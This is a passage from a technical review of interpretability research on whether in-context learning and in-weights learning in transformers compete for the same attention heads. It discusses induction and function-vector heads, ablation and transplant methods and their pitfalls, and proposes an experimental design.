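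Ablation also suggests that copying and other forms of ICL share components. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but did less damage in the HAPAX model and still less in the stricter variant. Şahin and colleagues conclude that HAPAX spreads ICL over more components. Ordinary training may make other forms of ICL rely on the same previous-token heads as copying, which would be closer to cooperation than to competition.

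They looked for the origin of the remaining prefix matching with a small transplant, without further training. They took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads also ranked highly at the end of ordinary training. The effect is small, but it suggests that the starting weights influence where induction heads form.

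Şahin and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who gave chosen tokens more or less weight when training a language model with 3 million parameters. This reweighting could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. They wanted to control the circuit, so their results provide little evidence about what else develops without it.

### Extra practice at copying

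Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They inserted short artificial sequences into natural text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, to test whether a model that shows more induction activity also relies on it more.

The experiments compared four kinds of training, each with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. One used only natural text, another added forward copies, a third added reversed copies, and the fourth added a mix of both. At first, an artificial sequence preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size received the same number of updates of the same length, so the artificial sequences replaced some natural text.

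At the two smaller model sizes, training with added copying made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. Sabry and Belz summarise this as a reliable increase in induction activity, but they measured the opposite at 1 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest and highest peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward copies. Reversed copying hardly developed at any size, even in models trained on it directly.

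The extra training on copying brought no consistent benefit. On standard benchmarks, the best copying regime scored within 0.3 points of training on natural text alone at every model size. On simple word tasks, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. Models trained only on natural text also predicted held-out text better at every size, although the gap narrowed as model size increased.

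Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of the finished models, which meant one head per layer because no layer had more than 24 heads. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy on the word tasks. The figure in brackets is the gap, in points, between this result and that of removing the same number of random heads.

| Training | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
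| Natural text only | 22.6% (39.6) | 14.6% (10.4) | 19.5% (15.5) |
| Forward copies | 4.9% (12.2) | 10.3% (14.1) | 14.5% (11.9) |
| Reversed copies | 5.3% (10.6) | 8.3% (7.1) | 12.9% (13.6) |
| Mixed copies | 19.2% (19.2) | 12.5% (12.5) | 8.7% (4.7) |

At every size, removing induction heads did the most damage to the model trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz infer that natural text makes a few heads indispensable, while extra training on copying creates backups. The results of removing random heads weaken this inference. At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between the effects of removing induction heads and removing random heads was smaller for natural text than for forward or mixed copies. Removing random heads also raised the accuracy of the smallest natural-text model by 17%, which suggests that the measurements at this size are noisy.

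The safer conclusion is that a head's induction score is a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head. Sabry and Belz did not test copying against a specific competing strategy. They suggest that larger models may rely more on their MLPs, which other research has linked to stored knowledge, but they didn't measure recall separately. Their study therefore provides little evidence about whether ICL and in-weights learning compete. Their results are a reason for caution when a study treats attention patterns alone as evidence that a strategy needs a head.

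### Heads that turn from copying to carrying the task

Other forms of ICL may also replace copying in ordinary training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head outputs a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital of this country".

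To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and replaced one head's output with its stored average. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

They called the top 2% of heads on each measure induction heads and function-vector heads. The two groups didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models, a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some of the ability to represent tasks.

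To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy on few-shot tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

Olsson and colleagues had measured ICL differently, as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and in models above 345 million parameters this measure depended more on induction heads. HAPAX gives similar evidence. The ordinary model's score on this measure jumped early in training, while the HAPAX model's worsened. When Şahin and colleagues considered only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary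 one. So the early jump in language models seems to reflect copying more than ICL in general.

The development of individual heads matters most to the question of shared components. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

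This closely resembles competition for components, in which a head gives up one function as it takes on another. It also resembles the first-layer heads in Omniglot, which switched from attending to the previous picture to attending to the label. But here both functions use the context, and other heads in the model continue to copy. The evidence also comes from checkpoints of ordinary training, so it cannot show that a head had to give up copying to take on the task.

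Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone that makes function-vector heads easier to learn, or the heads may combine induction with another function, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. They prefer the first explanation because removing heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores still has a large effect. They admit it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

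One proposed test of the stepping-stone idea is to remove induction heads during training. HAPAX comes close to doing this, and function-vector heads still formed and remained important for abstractive tasks. A sudden, strong induction phase is therefore not necessary for function-vector heads to form. A weaker phase might still help, since the HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and several weaker ones.

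### Copying heads by duplicating layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* studies two kinds of models that reuse layers. Grown models start with four layers and repeatedly duplicate a block of four, and the copies then train separately. Looped models apply the same block of layers more than once to each input. The paper mainly compares these models with an ordinary 36-layer model of about 3 billion parameters.

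Duplication spread induction heads through the grown model. Its twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from four heads in the original layers, and ten of them from two of those. Each duplication is a transplant within a single run, except that the copied weights can still change. The early duplications disrupted prefix matching, but it soon recovered.

When removing induction heads or function-vector heads, the experimenters spared the top 2% of the other type, as Yin and Steinhardt did. In all three models, removing function-vector heads harmed performance on tasks shown by examples more than removing induction heads did. When the experimenters removed larger shares of induction heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so they relied more on those heads. Each kind of model was trained only once, so some of the difference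 could be due to chance.

Measurements at each position in the text help explain why the two measures of ICL disagree. When the experimenters removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing later in the text. A measure that subtracts the error at one position from the error at another misses damage that is equal at both, so function-vector heads can matter for later tokens without affecting that measure much.

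In these ablations, the competing strategy is again another form of context use. In-weights learning (IWL) is the competing strategy only in a separate Omniglot experiment with fixed labels. There, over 40 million steps and four seeds, grown and looped networks retained more in-context learning (ICL) and developed less IWL than an ordinary 12-layer network. The paper suggests that reusing early computations makes ICL harder to displace, but the ablations can't test this because they were done in the language models.

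The grown Omniglot network also performed much like the four-layer network it started from, so its advantage may come from that shallow start rather than from duplication. The ordinary 12-layer network, with 96 heads, retained less ICL than the four-layer network, with only 32. If ICL faded because of a shortage of heads, we would expect the opposite. However, depth also affects learning speed. When random labels made recall useless, the 12-layer network took longer than the others to acquire ICL.

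## What an intervention on a subcircuit can and cannot establish

Adding layers to a network changes both the number of heads and the speed of learning, so comparing deep and shallow networks cannot isolate the effect of either. Removing, freezing or transplanting a subcircuit is more precise, but usually still changes more than one thing. How much this matters depends on the claim. An experiment can be good evidence that a strategy can use a subcircuit but almost no evidence that two strategies compete for it.

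### Four claims about a part

When researchers write that a strategy depends on a head or layer, they may mean any of four things:

- The part is sufficient: supplying it makes the strategy work.
- The part is necessary: the strategy fails without it.
- The part is used in normal training: it contributes to the strategy in an ordinary run.
- The part is contested: two strategies need it in incompatible states.

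A part can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If two heads can each copy the right label well enough to decide the answer, either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If one head marks the label and another copies it, both are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone.

In a trained network, researchers test these claims by exchanging activations between a run on a normal input and a run on a corrupted input, which lacks the information needed for the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a corrupted activation into the normal run (noising) tests necessity, while putting a normal activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency.

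Claims that a subcircuit is necessary or sufficient change their meaning if the network keeps learning after the intervention. Three previous-token heads were necessary for ICL in a finished checkpoint, but ICL still formed in a network trained without them. A frozen second layer from a CIWL network was sufficient for ICL only because a new first layer could learn to work with it.

| Claim | Interventions that bear on it | What can mislead |
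|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Checkpoint swap, transplant, keeping only one part | The strategy may normally do the same job with a different part |
| Necessary | Removal from a checkpoint (for the finished network) or throughout training (for learning) | Other parts may compensate, or the removal may disturb the rest of the network |
| Used in normal training | Measurements and removals at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run | A part may matter at one checkpoint without having shaped what came later |
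| Contested | Holding the part in the state that one strategy needs while the other trains | Holding the part may also change the error that drives learning |

A part can meet the first three descriptions for both strategies without the strategies competing for it. The second layer of the Omniglot network seems to be such a case, because ICL and CIWL can use it in much the same state. Evidence of competition has to show that the state that suits one strategy harms the other, and that neither strategy can easily move to another part of the network.

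Claims about training also require repeated runs. Testing a checkpoint on 5,000 sequences measures that checkpoint precisely, but each training run is only one observation of how training goes.

### Freed parts and restored error

Blocking ICL during training frees the heads that ICL would have used and leaves in place the error that ICL would have removed. Either effect could speed up CIWL, so faster CIWL growth after the block doesn't by itself show that the two strategies share capacity.

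The shared-vector model that Singh and colleagues proposed helps separate the effects. The growth rate of d, the part that only CIWL uses, has one term that depends on the error ICL leaves and another that depends on the conflict over the first layer. In an ordinary run, both terms change as ICL forms. The table shows what happens if we set them separately, with a complete second layer and the values from the earlier calculation for the blocking experiment.

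| ICL's output | First layer | Growth rate when d = 0.1 | Value at which d settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Occupied by ICL | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Present | Free | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Absent | Occupied by ICL | 1.96 | 0.92 |
| Absent | Free | 1.98 | 1.00 |

Blocking ICL corresponds to moving from the top row to the bottom row. Nearly all of the speed-up comes from the restored error. Freeing the first layer alone raises the rate only from 0.16 to 0.18, even though competition for that layer is built into the model.

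The conflict over the first layer shows up later. While ICL's output is present, d reaches its target if the layer is free but settles at half the target if the layer is occupied. These values depend on α, the chosen strength of the conflict, but they suggest measuring CIWL's final strength as well as how quickly it starts.

### A two-by-two design

The experiment proposed here is meant to separate the two effects, and none of the studies discussed so far ran it. It uses the standard Omniglot data, on which both strategies work. In every run, no trainable first-layer head may attend to the preceding token, which keeps the network from developing ICL by itself. The experimenter then controls ICL's output and ICL's parts separately.

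A program supplies ICL's output by adding a score for the label that ICL would have copied. The experimenter knows which context picture matches the query, so that label is easy to compute. The program should be as accurate and confident as real ICL near its peak, so that it removes a similar amount of error. It runs during training but not during the CIWL test.

To occupy the components ICL uses, the experimenter clamps some first-layer heads to previous-token attention. If these heads wrote their normal output into the residual stream, the second layer could use it to build ICL. Each head therefore writes the output it would have produced on another, randomly chosen sequence, which is realistic but useless. A control run could add the same kind of output without clamping any heads, to check that it isn't what slows CIWL.

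| ICL's output | ICL's parts | Competition for components | Competition through the loss | Speed difference alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Free | CIWL forms early | CIWL forms early | Same timing in all four |
| Absent | Occupied | CIWL forms late or stays weak | CIWL forms early | Same timing in all four |
| Present | Free | CIWL forms early | CIWL forms late | Same timing in all four |
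| Present | Occupied | CIWL forms late or stays weak | CIWL forms late | Same timing in all four |

If both kinds of competition occur, CIWL should do worst when ICL's output is present and the heads are occupied. The existing experiments cover only two of the four combinations. The standard run has both while ICL is strong, and the blocking run has neither, so the two runs differ in both factors.

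Three first-layer heads carried ICL at its peak in the standard run, but occupying three leaves five free for CIWL, so the experiment should also occupy more heads, up to all eight. CIWL might form even with all eight occupied, because a one-layer network can learn it. Its timing and final strength are therefore more informative than whether it appears.

The program supplies ICL's answers without training the second layer, so ICL cannot help CIWL by building shared parts. This simplifies the comparison, but the timing will not match an ordinary run. It would also be worth repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent, since Adam can hide the effect of a weaker error signal.

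### When other parts compensate for a removed one

Removing a part from a trained language model often does less damage than the part's own contribution would suggest, because later parts change their output when it is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was knocked out in models recalling facts, another layer's effect increased. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in models of several families and sizes and found the same behaviour on the full range of training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the total effect ended up larger than before the removal.

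Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms that partly offset the removal of an attention head. One is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the output. If removing a head makes the stream's vector shorter, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. In the other, which they call anti-erasure, a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes cancel less when the head is gone. Suppose a head raises the score of the right answer by 2 and the neurons lower it by 0.5 in response. If removing the head also removes that response, the score falls by only 1.5.

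The damage measured after removing a head combines the head's own effect with the responses of later components. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether an answer should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the one that compensates after the removal. In a study of competition between strategies, a researcher who removes a head and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the head was free for a rival strategy to use.

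Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network, with all the weights fixed. It differs from a network learning to use other heads when it trains without certain ones. To measure a head's direct effect, an experimenter can hold later activations at their values from the intact run, as the pattern-preserving ablations did for attention.

### What replaces a removed part

Removing a part means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average output over a reference set, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces a fourth option, which replaces the output with a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

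Zero ablation may set a component's output to a value it almost never produces. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that all components read from the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later layers an unfamiliar input. Its method had to keep more of the model to maintain good performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

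*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how misleading an ablation result can be. A small language model answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero reduced its margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new questions, so the selected neurons seemed to hold information about capitals.

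But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. A typical activation had a size of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. Zeroing the neurons had removed a nearly constant signal that the rest of the model relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. The choice of replacement value mattered less in a second experiment, with questions that required two steps of reasoning, where values from unrelated questions did about as much damage as zeros.

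Removing first-layer Heads 1, 4 and 7 from the Omniglot checkpoints leaves the same uncertainty. Accuracy on the ICL test fell to chance, as one would expect if the second layer lost information about which picture preceded each label, but a general disturbance could have had the same effect. The first interpretation would be much better supported if the CIWL score stayed roughly the same under the same removal, or if mean ablation gave the same result.

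Zero ablation is only one source of unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a network into internal states it does not normally enter. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits that normally play no part in the behaviour, so the experiment may appear to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

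Clamping a head to zero throughout training lets the network adapt, so the zero is no longer an unfamiliar value. But the network may then learn a different solution from the one it would learn in ordinary training.

### Matched controls

A drop in performance after removing a head means little without knowing how much removing other components would affect performance. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, made this comparison in eight small language models. In each, he zeroed the head with the strongest induction attention and measured how much worse the model became at an artificial copying task. He compared the result with removing each of 24 random heads and with removing the whole MLP block in the same layer.

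| Model | Damage without top induction head | Damage without MLP in the same layer | Top head compared with random heads (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

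Negative damage means that copying improved. The z value is the number of standard deviations by which the damage from removing the top head exceeds the average for random heads. Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the top head in five models and less in two, while in Pythia-410M it improved copying. Removing the top head did clearly more damage than removing random heads in only three models.

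Comparing the top head with random heads changes how we interpret the raw damage from ablation. In Pythia-70M, ablating the top head did a lot of damage, but so did ablating random heads. In Pythia-410M, ablating the top head did one-fifteenth as much damage, but this stood out more from the damage done by ablating random heads in that model.

The MLP comparison is less well matched. In a standard transformer layer with 12 heads, the MLP block has about 24 times as many weights as a single head, and zeroing it may disturb later layers more. The results therefore do not show that MLPs do the copying, but they show that damage from removing an induction head is, by itself, weak evidence that copying depends specifically on that head.

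For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most, then removed either these or a random set with the same number of each. Removing a task's own circuit usually did more damage than removing the random set, but only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. The latter difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

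The circuits for different tasks shared many parts. In one model, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which may do general work that every task needs. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that they were of little use for understanding a task as a whole.

Two strategies may both need a part only because the model needs it in general. A fuller test for ICL and CIWL would separately remove the parts that matter most to ICL, the parts that matter most to CIWL, and a random set of the same kind, and measure both strategies after each removal.

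Damage to two different abilities is hard to compare. Saldaña Ulloa tried to find parts whose removal harmed a model's ability to recognise correct text more than its ability to produce it, or the reverse, but withdrew the analysis. A few removals did so much damage that three methods of putting the two abilities on a common scale mostly measured how badly the model was broken. Both scores also included the probability of the correct text. Changes in that probability explained 96% of the variation in damage to production and 57% of the variation in damage to recognition, so the two would have appeared linked in any case.

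In the Flip test, anything that weakens one strategy automatically favours the other. If removing a head raises the Flip score from 0.3 to 0.6, the removal may have weakened CIWL or strengthened ICL. The separate ICL and CIWL tests avoid this ambiguity, but a 20-point loss on one may not reflect the same amount of internal damage as a 20-point loss on the other.

### Whether the evidence identifies a single circuit

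Even with good controls, several circuits may fit the same evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Under mild assumptions, a large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different subsets must produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores clearly above the alternatives, these small differences in output don't change its predictions.

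Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a token from earlier in the text, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different circuit diagrams for ICL and CIWL would therefore not be enough to show that the strategies have separate mechanisms.

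Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the context when given one cue and recall a memorised answer when given another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts, and the method detected the difference. Copying and recall can therefore occupy separate parts of one small network. But these networks had to learn both rules, whereas either strategy is enough for the Omniglot task.

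Networks with the same accuracy can also differ in how many parts they need. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks that all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that could carry the relevant information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one language model, the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from two to three during training and later shrank back to two. A change in the circuit between checkpoints therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has changed strategy.

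The most radical objection concerns causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if some map links interventions on the algorithm's variables to corresponding interventions inside the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without limits on this map, causal abstraction becomes vacuous, because many algorithms fit the same network. With flexible maps, its experiments matched an algorithm to randomly initialised models with more than 80% accuracy.

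*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) probably offers the strongest reply. It accepts that even a contrived map may count as an implementation in a minimal sense, because intervening through it does control the network. But it distinguishes implementation from good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. A contrived map is unlikely to do this.

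This reply works well for transplants, because the experimenters chose a whole layer in advance and did not search for a map that would make it fit. A frozen second layer from a CIWL network allowed ICL to form, and that result holds however one describes the layer's algorithm. The objection is stronger against the suggestion that the first layer produces stand-ins for typical pictures, because other descriptions might fit the same results.

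Predicting new cases does not always show which explanation is correct, though. The shared-vector model correctly predicted that ICL would persist when the matching pictures were identical, but competition through the loss would lead to the same prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that identifying the true algorithm requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

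Narrower claims are easier to establish. He and colleagues use the information each intervention provides to calculate how many interventions a claim requires. D* is the average information per intervention that separates the actual network from the most similar network in which the claim is false. A guaranteed confirmation with an error rate of α needs at least log(1/α)/D* interventions on average, which is about 300 for α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims in seven language models this way.

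A claim such as "some set of at most three heads is sufficient" can be true even if several such sets exist. The claim that ICL fades because CIWL needs the heads ICL uses is harder to test, because it concerns the course of training and each new observation requires another run.

*Position* (2026) proposes that papers making causal claims should list the assumptions behind those claims and test at least one. The blocking experiment, for example, relies on the assumption that preventing previous-token attention affects CIWL only by removing ICL. Researchers could test this by applying the same block to a network trained on CIWL-only data, where ICL is useless. If CIWL formed at a different speed with the block than without it, the block would be affecting CIWL in some other way.

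### How far the findings depend on the architecture

The best evidence about shared components comes from a two-layer network without MLPs, and changing that network can determine whether ICL emerges. ICL emerged with learned position encodings but not with the two alternatives Singh and colleagues tried, fixed sinusoidal and rotary encodings. They suspect that previous-token heads are harder to learn with those alternatives. Larger networks developed ICL without learned encodings.

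Whether ICL appears seems to depend on the combination of encoding and task difficulty. The network in the 2024 clamping study had the same depth and used rotary encodings, yet it formed induction circuits on a task with far fewer characters to tell apart. This also makes it harder to generalise about competition in the first layer, since how hard it is to form and keep previous-token heads may differ between architectures.

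In the variant with MLPs and only five pictures per class, ICL faded and then returned. Neither kind of competition predicts this return without some further change. If ICL faded because CIWL took over its heads, some of those heads must have become available again, perhaps because the MLPs had begun to store the associations. If it faded because too little error was left to maintain it, a new source of error must have appeared. Swapping layers between checkpoints from before, during and after the period when ICL was absent could help distinguish these possibilities.

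The strategy that replaces ICL may also depend on the architecture. With few classes and few pictures per class, the networks with MLPs developed much more pure IWL than the attention-only networks. An association stored in an MLP doesn't have to use an attention head, so a conflict over first-layer heads could be weaker or absent in these networks. Researchers have so far done the layer swaps and transplants that would test this only on the attention-only network, but almost all the language models in which they hope to understand ICL have MLPs.
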